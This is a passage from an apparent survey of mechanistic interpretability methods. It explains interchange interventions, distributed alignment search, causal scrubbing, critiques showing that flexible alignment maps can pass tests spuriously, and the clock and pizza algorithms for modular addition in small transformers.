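As with the stages that different language models share, two processes can easily show a similar order if both start with individual words and add context, even if they add it in very different ways. One control is to replace the middle layers with blends of the first and last layers in gradually changing proportions. If the blends match the brain's timing just as well, the match doesn't depend on anything specific that the middle layers compute. In the regression studies, researchers knew the convergence rates of the candidate algorithms, so they could exclude one that was too slow. A correlation between layer order and delay excludes much less when there is no explicit alternative to compare it with.

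Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, compared how a model arrives at its answer with measures of human processing. One idea from psychology is that a tempting wrong answer can interfere with the right one. Someone asked for the capital of Australia might think of Sydney before settling on Canberra, and a model might similarly favour Sydney in its middle layers. Using 20 open models and six kinds of task, Hu and colleagues looked for signs of such interference, then tested whether changes across layers help to predict human processing.

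They compared these predictions with ones based only on the model's final output. This control matters because a model is often less certain about questions that people also find hard, so its output alone might predict human difficulty. Measures of change across layers improved the predictions, so the layers contain information about human processing that the output doesn't.

That information could still come from the questions. An unfamiliar fact or an attractive wrong answer could delay both a person and a model even if they reason in different ways, just as uneven data slow down many different regression algorithms. Hu and colleagues also found that larger models did not always process questions in a more human-like way, so a model's size does not reliably predict how closely its layers will follow human processing.

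## Swapping internal states to test for an algorithm

A proposed algorithm implies which answers a network should give and how each answer should change if an intermediate variable took a different value. Interchange interventions test the implied changes by copying part of a hidden state from the network's run on one input into its run on another. They therefore help test the third criterion for sameness, equal causal structure.

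### One swap, step by step

The test has five steps:

1. Write the algorithm as a causal graph, with an arrow from each variable to the variables that depend on it.
2. Choose a layer of the network and an alignment map, which says which part of the hidden state stands for which variable.
3. Run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source. Then run it on the base again, but replace the part that stands for the variable with its value from the source run.
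4. Make the same change in the algorithm. Give the variable the value it has for the source, keep the base input otherwise, and work out the answer.
5. Check whether the network and the algorithm agree, and repeat this for many pairs of inputs.

The share of swaps on which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

In this example, the task is to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The circuit M, introduced earlier, computes B1, whether the objects in the first pair match, and B2, whether those in the second pair match. It answers yes if B1 and B2 are equal. The base is (A, B, C, C) and the source is (D, D, E, F).

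| Run of the algorithm | First pair matches (B1) | Second pair matches (B2) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (A, B, C, C) | no | yes | no |
| Source (D, D, E, F) | yes | no | no |
| Base with B1 from the source | yes | yes | yes |

The right answer to both inputs is no, but if the swap transfers only B1, the network should answer yes. The answer would stay no if the swap had no effect or if it carried over the source's final answer.

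Other input pairs are less informative. With (D, D, E, E) as the source, the source's own answer is yes, so copying the final answer would also pass the test. If both inputs have the same B1, the swap should change nothing, so even a part of the hidden state that the network ignores would pass. When matching and non-matching pairs are equally common, the inputs have the same B1 half the time, so an accuracy of 0.5 on this task is no evidence for the algorithm.

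Researchers don't need to know in advance which numbers represent "the objects match", because the source run supplies them. But the alignment map has to be consistent. Geiger and colleagues note in *Causal Abstraction* that two inputs may produce the same values in the chosen part of the network even though the algorithm's variable differs between them, in which case the alignment fails.

### Learning a rotation

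A swap can also fail because the researchers chose the wrong part of the hidden state. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "x1 and x2", where 1 means true and 0 means false. Its two hidden units hold

h1 = 0.94 × x1 − 0.34 × x2

h2 = 0.34 × x1 + 0.94 × x2

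and it answers "true" if h1 + h2 is more than 1.8. Only the input (1, 1) reaches this, with 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88.

When the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), giving the first variable its source value should make the answer "true" according to the algorithm. But copying h1 from the source leaves the units at 0.60 and 0.94, which sum to 1.54, so the network still outputs "false".

The algorithm is right, but the alignment is wrong because the network's weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each unit holds a mixture of x1 and x2. If we rotate the hidden states back, the base becomes (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's and rotating forward again gives 0.60 and 1.28, and the network outputs "true".

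Researchers don't know the right rotation for a trained network beforehand, so distributed alignment search (DAS) learns one in which each variable has its own coordinates. They choose a layer and the number of coordinates per variable, then perform many swaps in the rotated space. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to bring the network's answers after these swaps closer to the algorithm's, while the network's weights stay fixed.

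Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained small three-layer networks to compare pairs of objects, then used DAS on them. The networks got every test example right, including those with new objects. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy for the algorithm with both B1 and B2.

| Alignment | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, 16 units per layer, 1 coordinate per variable | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
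| Rotation, 16 units per layer, 8 coordinates per variable | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Rotation, 32 units per layer, 2 coordinates per variable | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Rotation, 32 units per layer, 16 coordinates per variable | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Best match found by searching groups of units | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Individual units closest to the learned rotation | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

The first layer matched the algorithm almost perfectly when the alignment included a rotation, but no alignment scored above 0.73 without one. Later layers scored low, probably because the network has begun to combine the two relations by the second layer. These low scores aren't evidence against the algorithm, which only requires the relations to exist separately at some point.

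These are the best scores from three runs, measured on the same pairs of inputs that DAS used to learn the rotation. Memorisation is still unlikely to explain them, since a rotation of 16 coordinates has only 120 adjustable angles and there were 640,000 training examples. DAS also failed on small untrained networks, though it did better when the hidden layer was far larger than the input.

Geiger and colleagues also tested two other algorithms that solve the task. One has B1 as its only intermediate variable and does everything else in the final step. It scored 0.85–0.99 in the first layer, as expected, since a network that computes both relations also computes the first. The other algorithm stores the identity of the first object and makes all comparisons at the end. It scored only 0.49–0.52 in the same layer. Both algorithms give the right answer to every input, so only the swaps could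 distinguish them.

### Replacing everything that should not matter

A swap leaves the rest of the base's hidden state in place, and the network may be using information there that isn't part of the algorithm. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a test that replaces this information too. For each variable, the test replaces the activations in the corresponding part of the network with those from a random input on which the variable has the same value. It replaces activations that are irrelevant under the hypothesis with those from any random inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

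For the base (A, B, C, C), causal scrubbing could take the part that carries B1 from any input whose first pair differs, the part that carries B2 from any input whose second pair matches, and the rest from any input at all. The answer should still be no. Causal scrubbing tests whether the output stays the same, whereas an interchange intervention usually tests whether it changes as predicted. The full procedure works backwards from the output and repeats the replacement for every variable on the way, so one run can combine dozens of inputs.

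Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. According to the hypothesis, two attention heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and contains equal numbers of both kinds, and a third head checks that no closing parenthesis comes too early. After scrubbing, the model scored 88% when the researchers specified where the first two heads get their information, 84% when they did so for the third head, and 72% when they did so for all three. On this scale, 100% is the model's normal performance and 0% is its performance with shuffled labels. The score falls because a more specific hypothesis allows more replacements and so has more ways to fail.

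In a two-layer model, they also tested the usual account of induction heads, in which the heads match the current token to an earlier copy. This account recovered only 35% of the model's performance. The figure rose to 86% after they let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and added other routes for information. The usual account therefore left out much of what the model does.

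The meaning of the remaining 14% is less clear, and in a comment a few months later the team admitted they were confused about how to interpret such scores. Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, wrote in a review of the work that the results had led the group to give up interpretability research. He also doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy models.

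A high score can also be misleading. If two features always occur together in the data, scrubbing can't show which one the network uses. An incomplete hypothesis can also score well. For example, if a hypothesis leaves out the negative name movers in GPT-2's indirect object circuit, scrubbing can remove their harmful effect on the right answer, which can make up for performance lost elsewhere.

### Inputs unlike those used to find the variable

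If a network uses a variable to solve a task, the variable should help predict what happens on unfamiliar inputs. Huang and colleagues tested this on several tasks besides the indirect-object task. In one, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had to say whether an item's price lies between two amounts. The algorithm compares the price with each amount and then checks whether both conditions hold. They located its variables using ordinary dollar prices, then changed the currency format, for example by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. The model's accuracy fell from 96% to 91%.

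They used the same swap-based check as for indirect objects to predict which of the new answers were right. It scored 0.856, where guessing would score 0.5. The model's confidence scored at most 0.631, and a probe on the last token of the prompt scored 0.627. On the original dollar prices, the same probe had scored 0.955, higher than the swap-based check's 0.907. The probe had apparently learned signs of a right answer that were reliable only for familiar prompts.

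Across the tasks, alignments with higher interchange intervention accuracy generally gave better predictions, but this pattern did not hold when the accuracy was close to 1. Some hidden states in early layers had strong effects on the output and still predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these values easily whether or not it goes on to get the answer right. They would prefer the alignment that predicts better when two do equally well on swaps.

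Swaps between different groups of inputs can also show whether the network stores a value in the same form for each group. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports average accuracies of 0.96–0.99 for such swaps in Pythia models with at least 160 million parameters. The swaps act on the residual stream at the position where the model makes its prediction. They never succeeded in layers 0 to 2, but their success rate then rose from almost zero to at least 73% within two to seven layers. These results suggest that the groups share a format, but they provide little evidence about the algorithm, because replacing the whole hidden state at that position after the last layer would transfer the source input's answer in any model, however the model had computed it.

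### What a pass adds, and what it depends on

Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the property. A successful probe supports only the first condition, while a successful swap also supports the second, because the output follows the new value. A swap can also illustrate the third. After the swap in the example above, the network gives the wrong answer because it treats A and B as a matching pair.

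Even when a network passes the test, it may be unclear what the variable represents. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also studied a version of BERT that classifies whether one sentence follows from another when a single word differs, as with "taxi" and "car". Their algorithm has one variable for whether the first word implies the second, and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. In layer 9, DAS found an alignment with an accuracy of 1.00. But a further rotation split the part that carried the implication into separate representations of the two words, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. Swapping both words has the same effect as swapping the relation between them, so the original test couldn't distinguish a representation of the words from a representation of the relation. When the same check was run on the network that compares pairs of objects, accuracy stayed at chance, which is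 better evidence that this network had computed the relation itself.

The score also depends on which inputs researchers swap. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small to evaluate statements of the form "(P and Q) or R". They first tested a hypothesis whose only variable was the final answer, and found an early location where it scored 0.78. They then grouped the inputs so that swaps within a group nearly always worked in both directions. In one group, "P and Q" was false, so the final answer equaled R. The location carried only R, but it had seemed to carry the final answer because the two often match.

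They repeated the analysis and found locations for "P and Q" and then for P alone. They concluded that the model evaluates the statement as written and not as "(P or R) and (Q or R)", which always gives the same result without using "P and Q" as an intermediate value.

The same method showed where a hypothesis about Gemma-2-2B-Instruct fails. The prompts list ten people and what each did, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and then ask who filled a cup. The hypothesis is that the model finds the item's position in the list and uses it to retrieve the name. The model answered over 98% of the questions correctly, but only 24% of pairs of inputs passed the swap test in both directions. The hypothesis worked mainly for the first three positions and the last, and failed for the six in between.

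High accuracy within a group can be weaker evidence than it looks. When Li and colleagues tried to isolate the language of a city in Llama-3.1-8B, swaps succeeded only 14.3% of the time overall but about 98% of the time among English-speaking cities, and similarly among Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should not change the answer, so a swap with no effect would also count as a success, which makes the failures between languages more informative.

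Researchers also have to choose a threshold for success, and a small change in the success rate can look like a change of circuit if it crosses that threshold. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) measures how few units can carry a variable with a success rate above the threshold. Between two stages of one network's training, this number fell from four to three because the success rate of the best set of three had just crossed 90%. The network's accuracy on the task was nearly perfect at both stages.

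Well-chosen interventions can separate the candidate algorithms researchers have thought of, but no set of swaps can rule out one that nobody has considered. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, repeatedly choose an intervention on which the remaining candidates disagree and discard those that predict the wrong result. They stop when no permitted intervention can separate the rest. In their main experiment, image classifiers could recognise digits by shape or by ink colour, because the two always went together in the observed images. An average of 13.6 changes per image was enough to establish which feature the network used.

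This guarantee holds only if the true account is among the candidates. In another experiment, the network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on. The procedure could still certify the surviving candidates, but 20 further random interventions refuted 69% of the certificates that covered that unit.

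## Why an intervention test can be passed too easily

Researchers usually learn an alignment map by adjusting it until swaps give the answers an algorithm predicts, so a high interchange intervention accuracy can come from the map as well as from the network. With a flexible enough map, a network can pass the test for an algorithm it doesn't use, or for a task it can't do. Even with a simple map, several algorithms may pass, or the swap may work through a route that plays no part in the network's normal computation.

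### Any algorithm for any network

Most alignment maps only rotate the hidden states. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) ask what happens if the map may recode each layer in any way at all, provided that the recoding is one-to-one. They prove that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that performs the task, and passes every interchange intervention. The proof needs five assumptions:

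- One can list the possible inputs one by one, as with strings of text.
- Different inputs always give different hidden states, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some hidden state that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm. It needs a unit for each variable, in layers that follow the algorithm's order, and at least one spare unit in every layer.
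- The network performs the task correctly.

These conditions are fairly mild. A transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the second, if we ignore rounding. The third could fail in theory for a model with a very large vocabulary, but language models seem able to produce every token in practice.

The proof works through the network layer by layer. Its main idea can be shown with the task of judging whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, where the variable B1 records whether the first pair matches. The hidden state identifies the input, so a map can compute B1, store it in one coordinate, and keep everything else about the input in the other coordinates. For the input (A, B, C, C), B1 is "no". If "yes" is swapped in from another input, B1 indicates a match while the other coordinates still record the first pair as A and B, a combination that never occurs in a normal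 run.

The map now has to translate this combination back into a hidden state. Because the combination is new, the network's normal behaviour doesn't determine which hidden state to use. We can therefore pick one that makes the network answer "yes", as the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. If we do the same for every possible combination, the network passes every test.

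In effect, the map contains a list of the right answers, and the network only has to turn a suitable hidden state into an output. Sutter and colleagues compare this to an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples.

### Untrained networks that pass

To see how much of this happens in practice, Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as alignment maps, which can bend the space of hidden states as well as rotate it. They first repeated Geiger, Wu and colleagues' experiment on small networks that compare pairs of objects. With rotations, accuracy for the algorithm that computes both relations again dropped in the deepest layer, but with reversible networks it was close to perfect in every layer. The earlier finding about where the network stores the two relations therefore depended on the choice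 of map.

They then tried networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The most complex map still reached over 80% accuracy on a task where 50% is no evidence for the algorithm.

For the indirect object task, they tested an algorithm with a single variable recording whether the giver is the first or second person named. They looked for it in the middle layer of Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm could be aligned with randomly initialised models of every size with 100% accuracy. Among the trained models, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task, but the algorithm could also be aligned with the smaller ones, though less accurately. The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but in these experiments a learned map could succeed even when the network couldn't.

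Training still reduced how complex the map had to be. The model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. A reversible network with eight layers scored nearly 100% before training and throughout it. Maps with one or two layers reached that score only as training went on, and rotations came close only in the fully trained model, roughly in line with the model's own accuracy.

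The simplest map that works is more informative than the best score. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to see a linear map's success as a sign that the trained model stores the variable linearly, but they say they can't justify this intuition formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can supply part of the solution.

A low score is ambiguous too. The algorithm that stores the identity of the first object scored about 50% with every kind of map, although further experiments suggested that the hidden states contain the object's identity. The reversible network was probably too small to use that information.

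### Implementation without explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and regard it as a stronger version of Putnam's and Searle's arguments that nearly everything implements every computation. Chalmers's main reply to those arguments was that a real implementation must also respond correctly to interventions. Here the network does respond correctly, as long as the map defines what counts as an intervention.

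They nevertheless keep their definition of implementation. With the right map, a researcher can change one of the algorithm's variables in the network without changing the others, and the network will behave as the algorithm predicts. If explaining a system only means knowing how to manipulate it, this explanation is complete. They even suggest reading the proof as a recipe for controlling a network in terms of any algorithm.

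In their view, such a mapping usually fails as an explanation because we usually want to explain more than the small sample of behaviour we have observed, including what the system will do after further training. Many tasks also have no exact boundary, so no benchmark contains every case of, for example, summarising a text. The map in the proof needs a separate entry for each combination of values, so it can't help with an input until someone has worked out the entries for it. If the network computes the variable itself, the variable should also take the right value on new inputs.

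One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. A map trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on the indirect object task when it was tested on sentences with different names. They conclude that generalisation should be central to this kind of analysis, so the two sides largely agree. But testing on held-out examples of the same kind is not enough, because the maps in Sutter and colleagues' main experiments worked on such examples even in untrained networks. Huang and colleagues set a harder test by changing the currency or the language of the names, and they used only linear maps.

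The theorem also affects comparisons between networks. If every network that performs a task implements every algorithm for it, any two such networks share all of those algorithms. Showing that both implement a particular algorithm would then add nothing to the fact that both can do the task.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Several explanations can fit even when researchers don't recode the hidden states. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler operations. One is to check that at least one input is 1, but not both. Another is to check whether the first is 1 but not the second, or the second but not the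 first. The two methods have different intermediate variables.

Méloux and colleagues searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they tested each circuit by removing everything outside it, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to read its units as logical operations such as "and" and "or", so that a unit's activations clearly separated the cases where the operation gives 1 from those where it gives 0. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, 45,543 in total.

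They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of units that could represent their variables. This time they required perfect interchange intervention accuracy. They found 159 mappings that met this condition, including some for each algorithm.

The larger number is less worrying for claims about algorithms, because those readings only have to fit the values in the circuit's ordinary runs, which is the second criterion for sameness, and nobody tested them by intervention. Many of the 159 mappings also place the same algorithm in different units, which leaves uncertain where the algorithm is but not which algorithm it is. However, two different algorithms both passed the intervention test perfectly in the same network, which is more serious.

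The small size of the task is probably part of the reason. XOR has only four inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so only 16 combinations of a base and a source can be used to tell two algorithms apart. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, but it did not fall significantly further beyond four functions.

Making the network larger had the opposite effect. The table gives the median number of explanations for networks with two hidden layers, excluding any network for which the search found none.

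| Units per hidden layer | Readings of circuits | Mappings with perfect intervention accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one reading.

Nobody can run an exhaustive search on a language model. The closest Méloux and colleagues came was a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They searched only its last few layers, which have three units each, and found 3,209 circuits that worked. They acknowledge that large models trained on varied data may differ, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

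One possible response is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which start from different basic quantities and make the same predictions. Similarly, two explanations of a network may both be acceptable if researchers only want to predict or control it and both work equally well. This response is less satisfactory for comparing networks. If each network fits several algorithms, two networks can match on one and differ on another, so the answer depends on which algorithm the researcher happened to test. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem, since in these experiments it didn't narrow the options to one.

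### A swap through a silent pathway

A swap can also succeed by using parts of the network that normally have no effect on the answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. They illustrate it with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units, H1, H2 and H3. H1 and H3 both hold x, while H2 is always 0. The output is

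0 × H1 + 2 × H2 + 1 × H3

Only H3 carries the input to the output in a normal run. H1 contains the right information but doesn't affect the output, and H2 could affect the output but never changes.

With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, copying H3 from the source changes the output to 5, as it should. But a swap can also act on H1 and H2 together, replacing their sum with the source's value, 5, and leaving their difference at its original value, 1.

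| Run | H1 | H2 | H3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no swap | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| H3 copied from the source | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Sum of H1 and H2 copied from the source | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The second swap works just as well without intervening on H3. It uses the information from H1 to activate H2. Learning an alignment map from the final output therefore does not favor H3.

Makelov and colleagues report a similar case in GPT-2 small. Using DAS, which learns a rotation, they found a direction inside one MLP that seemed to carry the position of the names in the indirect object task. According to Wang and colleagues' analysis of the circuit, that MLP contributes almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues argue that such directions probably exist in every MLP between two components that pass a feature along the residual stream, and they find it implausible that all these MLPs represent the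 feature.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They agree that such directions will be common but attribute this to how networks arrange information. Hidden states vary with the input in many directions, and there is no reason to expect these to exclude the directions that later layers ignore.

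Wu and colleagues also criticise the test that Makelov and colleagues use to detect illusions. The test removes the part of a direction that the next layer ignores and repeats the swap with what is left. If the effect shrinks a lot, the direction counts as illusory. When Wu and colleagues apply this test to H3, the obviously correct choice in the tiny network, the output is only 1.8 instead of 5, while the misleading direction gives 2.6.

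These figures depend on whether the remaining part is rescaled to length one, as Wu and colleagues say the original code does. With rescaling, both swaps give exactly 5 and the test accepts both directions. In this example, then, the test fails to separate them with or without rescaling.

Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. Makelov and colleagues had measured how far the swap narrowed the gap between the scores of the two names. The swaps shifted the scores but hardly ever produced the answer that the algorithm predicts. For the directions in MLPs, the interchange intervention accuracy was between 0% and 4.2%, although the model gets 91.6% of the sentences right. Wu and colleagues take this as a failure to find anything. By that standard, the experiment doesn't show that a high accuracy can be illusory, though the tiny network shows that it is possible.

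Part of the dispute is about what an explanation is for. Either direction is useful for controlling the network, but they don't both show how it normally reaches its answer, because H2 plays no part in a normal run. Claims that two networks run the same algorithm are usually about how the networks normally reach their answers.

### Parasite features

More recent experiments produce high accuracies of this misleading kind. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with a rule that makes the verb singular after a masculine subject and plural after a feminine one. No competent model of English follows this rule, and a model would still produce "the woman next to the counter is". But its hidden states probably separate men from women along one direction, and another direction influences whether the verb is singular or plural. An alignment map can join these two directions.

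Suppose one value in the hidden state is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman" and has no effect on the verb. A second value makes the verb plural when it is positive. It is −0.5 for both subjects because both are singular. The sum of the two values is −1.5 for "man" and 0.5 for "woman". If we copy the sum from "woman" to "man" and leave the difference unchanged, the two values for "man" become 0 and 0.5. The model now outputs "the man next to the counter are". Gender appears to control the verb, but only because the map adds the gender value to the value that controls the verb.

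Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a connection a parasite feature. Neither direction has to be inactive in normal use, since a model uses gender to choose pronouns and number to choose verb forms. Sutter, Yao and colleagues therefore regard the illusions of Makelov and colleagues as a special case of parasite features. They prove that an invertible linear map can always create the connection if the first direction separates the inputs into tight enough groups and the second reliably steers the output. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

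The map in these experiments could rotate the hidden state and then stretch or skew two of the coordinates. This slight freedom beyond rotation was enough to give the subject's gender strong control over the verb in Pythia-1B, while rotations alone had a weaker and less consistent effect.

The gender rule is not a plausible hypothesis, so the same group also tested one that is: when Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it computes a variable that records whether to carry a one into the tens. If so, swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work using rotations had failed to find this variable, although the model gets over 99% of such sums right. With the slightly freer map, the swaps succeeded, most clearly at layer 20.

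This would normally count as good evidence that the model uses a carry variable. To check, Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved hidden states to many points in the two-dimensional plane that the map had found, and recorded the model's answer at each point. Sums with a carry were separated from sums without one along one direction, but the answer rose or fell by ten along the perpendicular direction. For subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

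They then removed the plane from the hidden state. The model still got 98.8% of the sums right, compared with 99.1% normally and an average of 99.12% when they removed random planes. If the model relied on this plane for the carry, many more answers should have been wrong, since 45 of the 100 pairs of final digits need a carry. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing component, so the small drop isn't conclusive. But together with the layout of the plane, it suggests the swaps worked through a connection made by the map.

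They also tested the same carry direction paired with changes in the answer other than ten. An algorithm in which a carry adds some other number would give wrong sums, and the model doesn't make those mistakes. Llama might still have a carry variable, stored in a form that these maps can't isolate.

### Restricting the map

The simplest defence is to restrict the alignment map. The theorem about arbitrary algorithms doesn't apply if the map must be linear, and for the carry variable, rotations gave no false pass. But a restricted map can also miss real variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks that learn to repeat a sequence of symbols. A vector's direction encodes the symbol and its length encodes the symbol's position in the sequence, so no rotation can separate the positions. They know of no such case in a large pretrained language model, but that may partly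 be because most researchers look only for linear representations.

The choice resembles the earlier problem with probes, where a more powerful probe finds more but may learn the task itself. Sutter, Minder and colleagues point out that researchers never agreed on a solution to that problem. A practical compromise is to report results for maps of increasing complexity and to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. Another useful control would be to search for a rule that the model clearly doesn't follow, like the one about gender and verbs.

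Some recodings are harmless however complex they are. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) considers representations in which each concept has its own block of numbers. Two networks could arrange the numbers within a block differently and still use the block for the same concept. The paper proves that recoding each block separately, and moving its numbers to other positions, preserves every causal abstraction built on the blocks, provided the alignment map changes to match. Any recoding that mixes blocks disturbs at least one such abstraction, though it may preserve others.

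Suppose x1 and x2 are separate variables, each 0 or 1, and we replace x1 with y1 = x1 XOR x2. To set x1 to 0, we now have to set y1 to the value of x2, so we are no longer fixing one variable at a chosen value. Recoding the circuit M* into M had the same problem.

Zaghw and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data, using networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. They edited a whole block in one network and translated the edit to separately trained networks. Only four of the ten other networks reconstructed the data well enough to include. In those four, the edits had nearly the intended effect, with a normalised error of at most 0.012.

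The theorem supports treating two networks as alike when their representations differ only within blocks. However, it takes the blocks and their meanings as given, and doesn't show how to find them or whether an alignment is genuine. We can tell that a map joining gender to verb number mixes two concepts only because we already know they are separate.

### New inputs and missing variables

Testing a map on new kinds of input should catch maps that depend on particular examples, like the ones that failed on unfamiliar names. It may be less effective against parasite features. If a model has a direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects in general, a map that links this direction to verbs could work for nouns it was never trained on. A stricter requirement, closer to what Geiger, Harding and Icard have in mind, is that the algorithm also predict what the model does without any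 intervention. The gender rule fails this requirement because the model doesn't use plural verbs after "the woman".

The carry algorithm is harder to reject this way because both it and the model give the right sums. Removing the supposed variable and comparing the effect with that of random removals, as in the Llama experiment, is more informative here.

Researchers can also trace where a variable comes from and what uses it. Makelov and colleagues did this for the position of the names in GPT-2 small. They found a direction in the residual stream that, like the suspicious one in the MLP, passed the swap test. Further experiments on the mechanism supported the residual stream direction's role in the model's normal computation. Unlike most studies, theirs could draw on earlier work by Wang and colleagues, who had already worked out which attention heads supply this information and which ones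 use it.

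## Arithmetic networks taken apart completely

Different groups have analyzed the same kind of small network trained on arithmetic and named different algorithms. Working out everything a network does should be the surest way to identify its algorithm, and these networks come closest to allowing this because researchers can test every possible input and account for most of the weights.

### Adding numbers on a circle

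The task researchers have studied most is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Modulo 12, the numbers run from 0 to 11 and then start again, so 10 + 5 gives 3. If we place the numbers 30 degrees apart around a circle, we can add them in at least two ways.

The "clock" method adds the angles. For 3 + 5, it adds 90 and 150 degrees to get 240, which is the position of 8. A network stores each point as a pair of coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle, so adding the angles means multiplying coordinates. With A and B for the two angles,

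cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

and the sine has a similar formula.

The "pizza" method averages the two points instead. Since 3 is at (0, 1) and 5 is at (−0.87, 0.5), the average is (−0.43, 0.75). This point lies inside the circle at an angle of 120 degrees, and doubling the angle gives 240. Doubling also works for pairs like 0 and 8, whose average lies in the opposite direction, at 300 degrees. Twice 300 is 600, which is the same direction as 240.

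The further apart the two inputs are, the closer their average is to the centre, and the average of opposite points is exactly at the centre. This is true of 1 and 7 and also of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. The pizza method therefore can't distinguish these pairs, but the clock method can.

Both methods then score each candidate answer by how well its angle, C, matches the result:

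clock score = cos(A + B − C)

pizza score = |cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C)

The extra factor in the pizza score is the length of the average. The table shows the right answer's score for several pairs that add up to 8.

| Inputs | Direction of the average | Clock score for 8 | Pizza score for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 120° | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 5 | 120° | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 and 6 | 120° | 1 | 0.5 |
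| 1 and 7 | none | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 8 | 300° | 1 | 0.5 |

With only one circle, a small error can produce the wrong answer, because when the answer is 8, it gets a clock score of 1 while 7 and 9 get 0.87. Networks therefore use several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each. On a circle with 150 degrees between consecutive numbers, 7 and 9 score −0.87. If we add the scores from both circles, 8 gets 2 and no other number gets more than 1.

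### From one method to two

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to add the rest. In its weights they found five circles and the clock formulas. Ten directions in the MLP's activations, a cosine and a sine for each circle, encoded the answer. When they kept only these directions, the predictions improved slightly, and when they removed them, the network did worse than guessing. Replacing 433 of the 512 MLP units with simple formulas did not affect accuracy.

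The network's outputs were a poor guide to how this method developed. The network first memorised its training examples. The circles then formed over about 8,000 passes through the data, while performance on new pairs stayed flat. The network started to get new pairs right only after the circles had formed.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that some networks use the pizza method instead. They compared two one-layer transformers that got every sum modulo 59 right. One had normal attention, which can multiply its inputs, and the other had constant attention, which gives every token the same weight and so can only add them.

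In the network with constant attention, the right answer's score depended strongly on the difference between the inputs, as the pizza formula predicts. When the researchers kept only one circle at a time, this network's accuracy fell to zero at certain differences, while the accuracy of the network with normal attention did not depend on the difference. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores for each circle, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

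Units in an MLP can double an angle because they can compute absolute values, and |cos T| − |sin T| is close to cos 2T. Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by running the MLP on every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains that the units do this by together approximating an integral, much as adding up thin strips approximates the area under a curve.

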